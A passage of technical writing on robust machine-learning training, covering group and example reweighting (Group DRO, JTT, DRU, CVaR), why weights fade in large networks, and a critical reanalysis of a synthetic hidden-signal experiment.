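The exponential loss, for example, is steeper than cross-entropy for two classes. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to an example's correct label, switching from cross-entropy to the exponential loss multiplies that example's effect on training by $1/p$. An example with $p=0.9$ has about 1.1 times the effect it had under cross-entropy, and one with $p=0.01$ has 100 times. Under mild conditions, training with the steeper loss still leads toward the classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution. Hu and colleagues concluded that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good because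 it makes the classifier sensitive to outliers.

Free weights can still help in some cases despite the theorem. If a model is too simple to reach the best possible classifier, a steeper loss may shift its errors to examples where they do less harm. Zhai and colleagues found that free weights can also help when each prediction comes from a model chosen at random from several. A single model with 90% accuracy has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha=0.1$. If five such models make their errors on different examples, so that at least four are right on each one, a random choice among them has a CVaR of 0.2 and the same average accuracy.

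### Tying the weights together within groups

Hu and colleagues' three theorems all depend on the adversary being able to give each example its own weight. To prevent this, they make all examples in a group share one weight. The user defines the groups, for instance by class, subcategory, or the time and place of data collection. Sharing weights assumes that only the groups' proportions will change, and the theorems no longer hold under that assumption.

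With $f(r)=(r-1)^2$ and a modest $\delta$, the worst case has a simple formula. If $R$ is the overall error rate, $R_g$ the error rate on group $g$ and $p_g$ the group's share of the data, it is

$$R+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_g p_g\,(R_g-R)^2}$$

The second term grows as the groups' error rates spread apart. At $\delta=0.5$, classifier A above scores 47.9%, B scores 36.7% and C scores 60.0%, which is the same ranking as by their results on the worst reviewer.

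Hu and colleagues compared ordinary training, free weights and group weights on eight datasets, using linear models and averaging over 50 random splits. They scored each model by its structural adversarial risk, the test error after an adversary has reweighted whole groups. They used classes as the groups on all eight datasets, and repeated the comparison on four of them with subcategories as the groups. The table gives five of these twelve comparisons, all in percent.

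| Dataset and groups | Risk, ordinary training | Risk, free weights | Risk, group weights | Plain error, ordinary training | Plain error, group weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult, classes | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 15.3 | 18.7 |
| letter, classes | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 | 14.3 | 19.3 |
| satimage, classes | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 | 25.2 | 32.2 |
| letter, subcategories | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 | 17.5 | 34.2 |
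| satimage, subcategories | 62.1 | 66.2 | 50.5 | 36.4 | 40.7 |

Group weights had a lower risk than ordinary training in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and free weights in only two. Group weights were expected to do well, because the score was the quantity they minimize and the test groups were the same as the training groups, so the failure of free weights is more informative. Group weights also usually raised the plain error rate, and nearly doubled it in the subcategory version of "letter".

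### Why Just Train Twice partly escapes

JTT also weights individual examples without using group labels, but Hu and colleagues' theorems don't apply to it directly because they concern weights that are the worst case for the model being trained. JTT sets its weights from an earlier model's errors and keeps them fixed, regardless of which examples the final model gets wrong.

In the example with the three reviewers, JTT's error set contained six of Ana's reviews, three of Ben's and one of Cleo's, each with a weight of 2. If the final model made five errors, its weighted error count would be 10 if all five were in the set and 5 if none were. On average, an error on one of Ana's reviews would count as 1.6 and an error on one of Cleo's as 1.1. Two classifiers with the same number of errors can therefore have different weighted counts, and the difference depends partly on which groups the errors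 fall in.

Weighting misclassified examples helps only if the error set contains information about the groups. JTT relies on a weak first model to provide this. The assumption, as Idrissi and colleagues describe it, is that a model trained for only a few epochs classifies by the spurious feature, so its errors tend to be the examples for which that feature is misleading. This worked fairly well on Waterbirds, where the error set included most of the waterbirds on land.

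JTT gets more information about the groups from the validation set, because practitioners choose $T$ and $\lambda$ by worst-group accuracy. If they instead chose these settings by the worst case over single validation examples, Hu and colleagues' first theorem would apply, and they would choose the settings with the lowest average error.

Weighting misclassified examples only partly avoids this problem, because the first model's errors may have little to do with the groups. With 1,252 reviewers and no single misleading feature, the model may misclassify many reviews just because they are hard or mislabeled.

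### Which new groups a guarantee covers

Worst-group accuracy was a floor for any mixture of the Waterbirds groups, and the same argument covers some groups that are new. Let $e_g$ be the classifier's error rate on group $g$. If a new group is a mixture of training groups in proportions $q_g$, then

$$e_{\text{new}}=\sum_g q_g\,e_g\ \le\ \max_g e_g$$

because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. If the error rate is at most 30% on every training reviewer, it is also at most 30% on a new customer whose reviews resemble Ana's 60% of the time and Ben's 40%. Sagawa and colleagues define the shifts that Group DRO guards against as all mixtures of the training groups.

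Few new groups will be exact mixtures. For the others, the bound needs an extra term:

$$e_{\text{new}}\ \le\ \max_g e_g+\min_q\ \text{TV}\Big(P_{\text{new}},\ \sum_g q_gP_g\Big)$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of examples. The bound follows from applying this definition to the set of examples that the classifier gets wrong. If the error rate is at most 30% on every training reviewer, and a new reviewer's distribution is within a TV distance of 0.1 of some mixture of the training reviewers' distributions, the error rate on the new reviewer is at most 40%.

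This bound is nearly useless when applied to raw text or pixels. Two people hardly ever write the same review, so the distance between their distributions of reviews is close to 1. But a classifier uses only certain features of its input, so it is enough to measure the distance between the joint distributions of those features and the label. Suppose waterbirds on land are missing from training. If a classifier uses only the bird, and the birds look the same on both backgrounds, the distance between waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water is zero. If it also uses the background, the distance may be large. The bound is therefore tighter for classifiers that rely on features shared by old and new groups.

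CVaR covers a wider range of shifts than group DRO. Its adversary can choose any distribution in which no example has more than $1/\alpha$ times its usual weight. This includes every subset that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the training data, even if nobody has defined it as a group. It also includes shifts inside a group, such as when a reviewer switches from writing mostly about books to writing mostly about shoes. Group DRO doesn't guard against such a shift, because it gives all of a reviewer's examples the same weight.

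The CVaR bound is pessimistic for small groups. To cover the 56 waterbirds on land among the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, $\alpha$ must be no larger than 0.0117. By the formula above, the CVaR is then the total number of errors divided by 56, as if every error fell on a waterbird on land. Using it to guarantee an error rate of at most 10% on that group would allow only five errors in the whole training set, whereas bounding the error rate of each of the four groups directly at 10% would allow up to 477. With $\alpha=0.2$, the value Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues used, the guarantee covers only subsets of at least 959 images. Sagawa and colleagues warn that very broad sets of shifts can produce models optimized for implausible distributions.

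Neither kind of guarantee covers signals absent from the training data, because weighting can't add examples. In the bound for new groups, the missing part is included in the distance. If 30% of a customer's reviews contain slang that no training reviewer used, and the classifier reacts to it, the distance from every mixture is at least 0.3. If all the reviews contain such slang, the bound is at least 100% and therefore uninformative.

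The limit also applies to new combinations of familiar signals. Mahajan and colleagues' formula for the missing Waterbirds group, waterbirds on land, gives landbirds on water a coefficient of −1. Mixture weights can't be negative, so no mixture of the other three groups can produce the missing one. A classifier may still do well on waterbirds on land, but only if it has learned features that carry over to them.

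### Why weights can lose their effect

A large network can fit every training example, which brings every loss close to zero. Any weighted sum of the losses is then also close to zero, so the weighted objective no longer distinguishes between classifiers that fit the data. The initialization and the training algorithm determine which of these classifiers training produces.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether weights still make a difference in that situation. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs for 1,000 epochs, with weight ratios between the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network called dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relation to that number. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on the label of a test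 image about as often (82%) as networks trained with the same class weights and different random starting points (78%). The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton mislabeled 5% of the training images.

They also found that an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss, preserved some of the weights' effect. So did batch normalization, a common technique for rescaling the signals inside a network. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. The weights' effect can also take a long time to fade. Practitioners usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but with extreme weights the results took more than 100 epochs to settle. Training for many networks in actual use may therefore end while the weights still matter.

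A linear classifier shows why the effect fades. Let $R$ be the length of its parameter vector and $m_i$ the margin of example $i$, meaning its distance from the decision boundary on the correct side. Once the classifier gets every example right by a clear margin, the weighted cross-entropy of an example is approximately

$$w_i\,e^{-R\,m_i}=e^{-R\left(m_i-\frac{\ln w_i}{R}\right)}$$

A weight of $w_i$ has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by $\ln w_i/R$. Training can keep lowering the loss by increasing $R$, which shrinks this shift. For a weight of 100, the shift is 0.46 at $R=10$ and 0.0046 at $R=1{,}000$. Training ends up near the max-margin classifier, which keeps the closest examples as far from the boundary as possible and doesn't depend on the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally analyze how the weights' effect fades in *Understanding the role of importance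 weighting for deep learning*.

That argument doesn't cover Group DRO and DRU, which change their weights during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends it to changing weights that settle at values above zero. The proof is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each training step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters that training can reach fits all the labels, so the weights affect the path training takes but not the parameters it ends at.

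Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, inverse-frequency weighting and Group DRO all arrived at the same parameters, and adding a small L2 penalty didn't change that. With a penalty 100 times as large, the three models' parameters stayed different, but the models no longer fitted the training data perfectly. This agrees with their result that if the training loss of a regularized, very wide network falls below $\varepsilon$, its outputs differ from those of ordinary training by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Their proofs cover only linear models and extremely wide networks that train for a very long time, so they don't show that weights are useless in a network of normal width when training stops early.

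The rules respond differently once a network stops making training errors. DRU's hybrid version, +M, has no examples left to upweight, so it becomes ordinary training. The whole-group version, +G, still gives some groups more weight, but their ranking is arbitrary because every group is at 100% accuracy. JTT keeps its original weights, although their effect may fade.

### Which examples a large model memorizes

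Fading weights can do harm because a classifier can fit the training data and still do badly on small groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that larger models often do worse on these groups. They trained models of many sizes with inverse-frequency weights. On CelebA, the smallest network, which couldn't fit all the training images, had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. In networks large enough to fit them all, worst-group error rose above 60% while average error fell. On Waterbirds, worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for every model that fitted all the training images.

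Their explanation is that large models tend toward solutions that require them to memorize fewer examples. They tested it on synthetic data with 3,000 training examples. Each example has 100 core features, which carry the true signal with a lot of noise, and 100 spurious features, which have little noise and match the label in 90% of examples. A classifier that added up the core features would be wrong on about 16% of the examples and would have to memorize about 480 of them. One that added up the spurious features would be wrong only on the 10% where they don't match the label, so it would have to memorize 300. Using the spurious features therefore requires less memorization, but it fails on new examples where those features don't match the label.

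Small models reached a worst-group error of 28.5% on these data, while the error of very large ones leveled off at around 55%. Large models no longer did worse when Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues either replaced the spurious signal with pure noise or made all the groups the same size.

Inverse-frequency weights balance the groups' influence on the loss but don't change how many examples a model must memorize, whereas subsampling reduces that number. In Waterbirds, a classifier that used only the background would have to memorize 240 of the 4,795 training images, but only 112 of the 224 left after subsampling to equal group sizes. In experiments by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, a large model trained on a subsample of less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group.

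Idrissi and colleagues built a toy model that shows the difference between weighting and subsampling. Each input joins three parts:

$$x=\big(4\,x_{\text{spu}},\ \ 1\,x_{\text{core}},\ \ 20\,x_{\text{noise}}\big)$$

The core feature is centered on the true label, +1 or −1. The spurious feature is centered on an attribute whose correlation with the label is 0.8 in training. The 1,200 noise features are unrelated to the label but let the model recognize individual examples. Every feature has a standard deviation of 0.15 before scaling. A model learns features with a larger scale faster, so it learns the spurious feature, which has a larger scale, before the core feature. The core feature alone would be enough to predict the label, with an error rate of about one in $10^{11}$.

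With ordinary training, the classifier used the spurious feature for most examples and memorized the rest through the noise, and its worst-group accuracy was poor. With subsampling, it relied on the core feature and did well. Inverse-frequency weighting also did well, but only when Idrissi and colleagues stopped training at the right moment, because worst-group accuracy fell after that. The toy model's core feature is so clean that a few examples are enough to learn it, which favors subsampling.

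### Stopping early, regularizing and discarding data

Early stopping and strong regularization both keep a network from fitting every example, so the weights affect which examples it gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with Group DRO under three training regimes on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are misleadingly common when the sentences contradict each other. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

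| Regime | Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization, long training | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

After long training, Group DRO had no real advantage over unweighted training on CelebA or MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, it still led by 17 points, so the effect of the weights doesn't always vanish. Strong regularization and early stopping helped only when combined with group weights. Without group weights, the networks did well on the larger groups at the expense of the small ones, and worst-group accuracy on the two image datasets was lower than after long training.

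Regularization also matters for the guarantees above because they concern error rates on new data. Under Group DRO, even with a strong L2 penalty, training and test accuracy differed by 15.4 points for the smallest group in Waterbirds, compared with 1.0 for the largest.

Later work found the same fading in newer networks. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) studied class balancing by training well past the usual stopping point, for example for about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA. On CelebA and CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not, upweighting the smaller class at first improved worst-group accuracy, which then collapsed to about the level reached without balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the small group inside the smaller class, and found that well-timed early stopping seemed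 to prevent it.

Discarding data to balance the classes can shrink groups that are already small. In Waterbirds, it removes about 70% of the landbirds, leaving only some 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. LaBonte and colleagues found that this lowered worst-group accuracy. Discarding helped on CelebA, where the only very small group is blond men, who all stay in the data because they belong to the smaller class. A mixture of the two methods, which discards part of the larger class and samples the smaller one more often, did best on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

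Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, proved that with unlimited data, inverse-frequency weighting and subsampling by group (which discards examples) have the same best solution, whatever the loss. In practice, the two methods differ because data are limited and a large network can memorize them. The difference was small when Welfert and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network, with strong regularization. On CelebA, worst-group error was 21.7% with weighting and 19.3% with subsampling, compared with 56.7% for ordinary training.

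### Theory from 2026

Most guarantees for worst-case training cover only convex problems, in which any local minimum is also the best solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, proved a guarantee for the simplest nonconvex case, a single artificial neuron with squared loss. Their algorithm finds parameters close to those of the neuron with the lowest worst-group loss. The squared distance between the two sets of parameters is at most a constant times that loss, plus a small error. The guarantee holds even if an adversary has corrupted the labels, but it assumes that the group labels are correct and that the inputs are well behaved. The number of examples required from each group grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. The result does not cover networks that can memorize their training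 sets.

Rules that train twice are hard to analyze because both models learn from the same data. The first model depends on every example, so each weight in the second stage does too. Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, derived formulas for the second model's test error that account for this dependence. The formulas apply to linear models when the numbers of examples and features are both large and in a fixed ratio. One special case is upweighting the examples that the first model got wrong, as JTT does.

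Cui and Lu analyzed a different problem, in which the first model selects the examples that people label next. For a fixed total number of labels, the final error was lowest when an intermediate share went to training the first model. With too few labels, that model selected examples poorly, while giving it too many left few for the examples it selected. It also selected poorly when it had barely enough capacity to fit its own training examples, because it overfitted. JTT depends on its first model in a similar way, but Cui and Lu didn't calculate worst-group accuracy, so their results don't show how long JTT's first stage should last.

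## A synthetic experiment with hidden group signals

Theory doesn't settle which rule does better on new groups with unfamiliar signals. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced DRU, tested this on artificial data in which they controlled the signals each group carried. They kept some signals out of the training set and compared ten training methods on new groups. Six of the ten form three pairs, and the two methods in each pair differ only in whether the extra weight goes to a whole group or to its misclassified examples.

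### How the data are made

Each group represents a user and has 75 examples. Each example has two numerical features and a label of 0 or 1.

Every example starts with a shared signal, which comes from the same Gaussian distribution in all groups, centered on zero with a variance of 4 in each feature. Some groups add a signal of their own, and all examples in such a group use the same one. There are four of these signals, each with a variance of 1 in each feature. They differ only in their centers:

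- Signal A: (0.25, 0.25)
- Signal B: (0.25, −0.25)
- Signal C: (−0.25, 0.25)
- Signal D: (−0.25, −0.25)

Each group also has a strength $a_g$, which the generator draws from a Gaussian centered on 0.75 and cut off at 0 and 1. If $s_i$ is the shared signal of example $i$ and $v_i$ is a fresh draw from its group's own signal, the features are

$$x_i = s_i + a_g\,v_i$$

In a group without its own signal, $x_i$ is just $s_i$. The label then depends on the sum of the two features:

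$$y_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sin(x_{i,1}+x_{i,2}) + \varepsilon_i > 0, \quad \text{otherwise } y_i = 0$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise with a variance of 0.25.

Suppose a group carries signal A at a strength of 0.75, and one of its examples has a shared signal of (1.2, −0.4) and a group signal of (0.5, 1.1). Adding 0.75 times the group signal to the shared signal gives features of (1.575, 0.425), which sum to 2.0. The sine of 2.0 is 0.91, so the label is 1 unless the noise falls below −0.91, which happens about 3% of the time.

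Because of the sine, the labels alternate in bands. Without noise, the label would be 1 for sums between 0 and 3.14, 0 for sums between 3.14 and 6.28, and so on in both directions. A classifier that matched all the bands would be right on about 86% of test examples, the highest accuracy possible given the noise. A classifier with a single straight boundary at a sum of zero would be right on about 68%.

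In the synthetic experiment, every group follows the same labeling rule, and a group's own signal changes only which feature values are common in that group. In review data, by contrast, a strict and a lenient reviewer may rate the same sentence differently.

### The four settings

Each setting has 1,000 training groups, 500 validation groups and 500 test groups, and the test groups are all new. The settings differ in how many groups carry their own signal and in which signals these are.

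| Setting | Groups with their own signal (training / validation / test) | Signals in training | Signals in validation | Signals in test | Hidden from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% / 80% / 80% | A, B, C, D equally | A, B, C, D equally | All, with B and D five times as common as A and C | None |
| 2 | 20% / 20% / 80% | A, B, C, D equally | A, B, C, D equally | Same as setting 1 | None |
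| 3 | 20% / 20% / 80% | B, C, D equally | A, B, C, D equally | Same as setting 1 | A |
| 4 | 20% / 20% / 80% | A, B equally | A, B equally | C, D equally | C and D |

Setting 1 has the mildest shift. In setting 2, every signal occurs in training, but each appears in only about 50 of the 1,000 groups. Liu, Zhang and colleagues regard this as realistic. They add that signals missing from training, as in settings 3 and 4, are also common in practice, because a training set is rarely large enough to include every signal found in new groups.

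Settings 3 and 4 test hidden signals to very different degrees. In setting 3, only about 33 of the 500 test groups carry signal A, because it is one of the two rarer signals in the test set. About 25 validation groups also carry it, so model selection can take it into account. In setting 4, about 400 test groups carry a signal that occurs in neither the training set nor the validation set.

### Training and tuning

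All methods trained the same three-layer network architecture, with a hidden size of 128 and a dropout rate of 0.5. The network is probably too small to memorize 75,000 training examples with noisy labels, so weighting groups or examples should still affect what it learns.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried cutoffs of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 for DRU, and factors from 2 to 5 for the rules with a constant factor, including JTT. They fixed Group DRO's step size at 0.01 and the length of each of JTT's two training stages at 5. They chose among the resulting models using a validation score that gives the worst groups the most weight.

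At a cutoff of 10, gDRU gives extra weight to ten of the 1,000 training groups and qDRU to roughly 100.

### Whole groups against their errors

The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test groups. The last column is the mean over the four settings.

| Method | What it upweights | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 54.7% | 52.0% | 50.7% | 50.7% | 52.0% |
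| Group DRO | Whole groups | 62.7% | 57.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| JTT | Errors, fixed set | 62.7% | 58.7% | 61.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% |
| Const+M | Errors, renewed every epoch | 45.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Worst+G | Worst group, all examples | 58.7% | 62.7% | 64.0% | 61.3% | 61.7% |
| Worst+M | Worst group, errors only | 62.7% | 58.7% | 61.3% | 62.7% | 61.3% |
| gDRU+G | Low-ranked groups, all examples | 60.0% | 58.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.7% |
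| gDRU+M | Low-ranked groups, errors only | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.7% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
| qDRU+G | Low percentiles, all examples | 61.3% | 61.3% | 62.7% | 65.3% | 62.7% |
| qDRU+M | Low percentiles, errors only | 64.0% | 65.3% | 69.3% | 68.0% | 66.7% |

Upweighting only the misclassified examples gave the better result in 10 of the 12 paired comparisons, including all eight under DRU. It did worse in two comparisons under the "Worst" rule, in settings 2 and 3.

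The margins amount to only a few test examples. In a group of 75, one example changes accuracy by 1.3 points, so qDRU+M's lead of 64.0% to 61.3% in setting 1 means 48 correct answers on its worst group instead of 46. Its largest lead, in setting 3, is 52 correct answers to 47. With 500 groups this small, the lowest accuracy also depends partly on chance. Average accuracy varies much less by chance because it is computed over 37,500 test examples, so the next table shows how many points the errors-only version gained over the whole-group version on both measures, with worst-group accuracy first.

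| Rule | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qDRU | +2.7 / +0.4 | +4.0 / +1.3 | +6.6 / +3.9 | +2.7 / +1.0 |
| gDRU | +5.3 / +2.6 | +6.6 / +2.2 | +2.7 / −0.4 | +2.7 / −0.4 |
| Worst | +4.0 / +1.2 | −4.0 / −1.2 | −2.7 / −1.1 | +1.4 / +0.2 |

The errors-only versions had higher average accuracy than their whole-group counterparts in eight of the 12 comparisons. Their accuracy on the group at the 10th percentile was higher in seven, equal in three and lower in two. Only qDRU+M did at least as well as its whole-group counterpart on all three measures in every setting.

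Across the three rules, the errors-only versions led by an average of 3.1 points of worst-group accuracy in settings 1 and 2, where training contains every signal, and by 2.2 points in settings 3 and 4, where some signals are hidden. The lead grew for qDRU but shrank for gDRU. The experiment therefore gives some support to using hybrid weighting for new groups in general, but much less to the idea that it is especially good at handling signals absent from training.

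Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that DRU clearly beats the other methods in all four settings, and that qDRU+M is the best version of DRU in all but the first. The first conclusion fits the hybrid versions better than the whole-group ones. Group DRO and JTT had higher worst-group accuracy than either whole-group version of DRU in setting 1, and Worst+G did in settings 2 and 3. Among the hybrids, gDRU+M matched qDRU+M on worst-group accuracy in setting 2 and had a slightly higher average. Liu, Zhang and colleagues write that qDRU+M improved average accuracy by more than 6 points over ordinary training, Group DRO and JTT in the settings with large shifts. In their results, it gained 12.1 and 13.5 points over ordinary training but only 4.7 to 5.3 over Group DRO and JTT.

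### Weighting errors without using groups

JTT and Const+M upweight misclassified examples regardless of the groups they come from. Without group labels in the training data, JTT reached a worst-group accuracy between 58.7% and 62.7%, about the same as whole-group weighting. Compared with Group DRO, Worst+G, gDRU+G and qDRU+G in each of the four settings, JTT scored higher six times, lower six times and the same four times.

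Const+M did much worse, with worst-group accuracy between 45.3% and 56.0%. It trailed JTT in every setting, by 17.4 points in setting 1 and 5.3 points in setting 3. Liu, Zhang and colleagues write that it performs even worse than ordinary training, but their figures show this clearly only in setting 1, where Const+M scored 45.3% and ordinary training 54.7%. The two methods tied in setting 2, Const+M led by 56.0% to 50.7% in setting 3, and it trailed by a single test example in setting 4.

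One possible reason is that Const+M updates its error set after every epoch. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues found that frequent updates lowered JTT's accuracy on Waterbirds. But frequent updates aren't always harmful, since qDRU+M also updates its errors after every epoch and had the best results in the synthetic study.

### The low scores of ordinary training

Ordinary training had an average accuracy between 66.9% and 70.2%, close to the 68% that a single straight boundary would give. These networks may not have learned the outer bands at all. All the weighting methods except Const+M had averages between 73.1% and 81.0%.

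The weights alone are unlikely to have caused this improvement. In setting 2, Worst+G raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 78.1%, although it gives extra weight to only one training group in 1,000. Even a factor of 5 increases the total weight by only 0.4%. Something else in the training runs, such as when training stopped, may have contributed. The comparisons between weighting whole groups and weighting errors are more reliable evidence than the comparisons with ordinary training, because the two methods in each pair otherwise follow the same procedure.

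### Why the hybrid might do better

The hybrid seems to do well partly because it uses group results to decide which errors count more. On the worst group, qDRU+M beat Const+M, which also concentrates on mistakes but ignores the groups, by 13.3 to 18.7 points.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether it helps to spread the extra weight over many groups instead of giving it all to the worst one. Among the errors-only rules, qDRU+M beat Worst+M in every setting, by 1.3 to 8.0 points. Among the whole-group rules, qDRU+G beat Worst+G in settings 1 and 4 but lost to it in settings 2 and 3. Spreading the weight seems to help more reliably when only the errors receive it.

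Neither test explains why it is better to leave out the correctly classified examples of a bad group. The simplest explanation is that the model has little left to learn from them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but later work suggests that it can be useful to vary the weights within groups. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, start from a small set of examples with group labels and use it to set the weights of a larger set without them. They estimate how the loss on a group in the small set would change if training gave example $i$ slightly more weight:

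$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{group}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ and $\nabla L_{\text{group}}$ are the gradients of the example's loss and the group's average loss with respect to the parameters, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss around the current parameters. A negative $I_i$ means that the example helps the group, so its weight should rise. The method combines the estimates for all the groups, with more emphasis on those with high error rates. It then retrains the network's last layer with the new example weights and repeats the process.

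Qiao and colleagues report an average gain of 1.0 point in worst-group accuracy over the best earlier method that used the same number of group labels. This modestly supports the explanation, since their rule differs from upweighting errors. An example that the model classifies correctly and confidently has a small gradient and so little influence, and it likewise gets no extra weight under +M. But a misclassified example with a wrong label may have a large harmful influence. Their method would then lower its weight, while +M would raise it if its group ranked low enough.

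On Waterbirds, by contrast, the number of examples from each group in JTT's error set mattered much more than which examples they were. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues replaced every example in the error set with a random one from the same group, whether or not the first model had misclassified it. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. Removing all the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered it to 80.7%. Waterbirds has only four groups, and one misleading feature explains many of the errors, so the result may not hold with 1,000 groups. Liu, Zhang and colleagues did not try the same replacement in qDRU+M, which would show whether the misclassified examples themselves matter there.

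The hybrid may also do better because it adds less weight. Suppose the worst group has 30 errors among its 75 examples. At a cutoff of 5, the lowest that Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried, DRU gives the worst group a weight of 2.81. The group then counts as much as 211 ordinary examples under +G and 129 under +M. If milder weights work better on these data, +M has an advantage unrelated to which examples it picks. A whole-group version with smaller weights would test this, but the study did not include one.

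These explanations would apply equally well if the training data contained every signal. To cover variation missing from the training data, Jo and colleagues not only reweight examples but also consider the effect of moving them a limited distance in the network's feature space, with a larger limit for smaller groups. None of the ten methods in the synthetic study does anything similar. They could still do well in settings 3 and 4 because the hidden signals hardly move the data. At a strength of 0.75, signal A shifts a group's average by 0.19 in each feature, while the shared signal alone has a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the feature values in a group with a hidden signal therefore also occur in other groups in the training data, where the labels follow the same rule.

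## What synthetic tests can and cannot show

With synthetic data, an experimenter can hide one signal, keep everything else the same and see what changes. The experimenter can also work out the highest accuracy any classifier could reach, which helps show whether low accuracy comes from a weak method or a hard problem. The test is easy to repeat because the generator can produce as many new groups as needed, of any size.

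A synthetic test is informative about hidden signals only if those signals make the task harder, and about worst groups only if some groups are harder than others. The calculations below use the settings and scores that Liu, Zhang and colleagues published for their hidden-signal experiment, but they did not make these calculations. The results suggest that the hidden signals in their experiment did not make the task much harder and that the groups did not differ much in difficulty.

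### How little the hidden signals change

The label depends only on the sum of an example's two features. A signal can therefore affect the correct answer only through that sum.

| Signal | Center | Average shift in the sum at full strength | Setting 3 training | Setting 4 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.25, 0.25) | +0.5 | Hidden | Shown |
| B | (0.25, −0.25) | 0 | Shown | Shown |
| C | (−0.25, 0.25) | 0 | Shown | Hidden |
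| D | (−0.25, −0.25) | −0.5 | Shown | Hidden |

B and C affect the sum, and therefore the label, in the same way. Setting 4 includes B in training but hides C, so one of its two hidden signals duplicates a known one. The other, D, is the mirror image of A, which is also in the training data, and lowers the sum by at most 0.5. The shared signal alone gives the sum a standard deviation of 2.8 if the 4 in its published description is a variance. If the 4 is a standard deviation, the spread is twice as large and the shift from D matters even less.

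A classifier might still use the two features separately, but the earlier bound for new groups limits the resulting harm. A test group that carries D at a strength of 0.75 and a training group that carries B at the same strength have centers that differ by 0.375 in one feature, which has a standard deviation of 2.1 in both groups. The total variation distance between the groups is about 0.07, and both follow the same labeling rule, so no classifier's true accuracy can differ between them by more than about 7 points. The actual difference is probably much smaller. The same limit applies to C in setting 4 and to A in setting 3. Only about 7% of the test groups in setting 3 carry A, so hiding it could change average accuracy by about half a point at most.

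The experiment also has no spurious correlation, because the labeling rule never changes and a group's signal barely predicts its labels. For example, signal A at a strength of 0.75 raises the share of examples with label 1 from 50% to about 50.2%.

The low scores of ordinary training probably come instead from the outer bands, which hold about 30% of the examples. A network that learns these bands becomes more accurate on every group, whatever signal the group carries. Settings 3 and 4 may therefore mostly measure how well each method fits a wavy boundary.

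### How low chance alone pushes the worst group

Even if a classifier is equally good on all groups, its measured accuracy will vary from group to group, because each group has only 75 examples. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this makes the differences between groups look larger than they are. For the variance of accuracy across groups, the expected value is

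$$\text{measured variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average sampling variance}$$

Other common measures, such as the largest deviation from the average, have the same problem, especially with small groups. When Lum and colleagues corrected for it on a real income dataset, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer did.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of many noisy measurements, so chance pushes it down. Suppose a classifier has the same true accuracy $p$ on all 500 test groups. The standard deviation of measured accuracy is then $\sqrt{p(1-p)/75}$, and the lowest of 500 values from a bell curve lies on average 3.04 standard deviations below the mean:

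$$\text{expected worst score} = p - 3.04\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{75}}$$

Ordinary training had an average accuracy of 68.9% in setting 3, which gives a standard deviation of 5.3 points and an expected worst score of 52.7%. The measured worst score was 50.7%. The table repeats the calculation for other methods, with all figures in percent.

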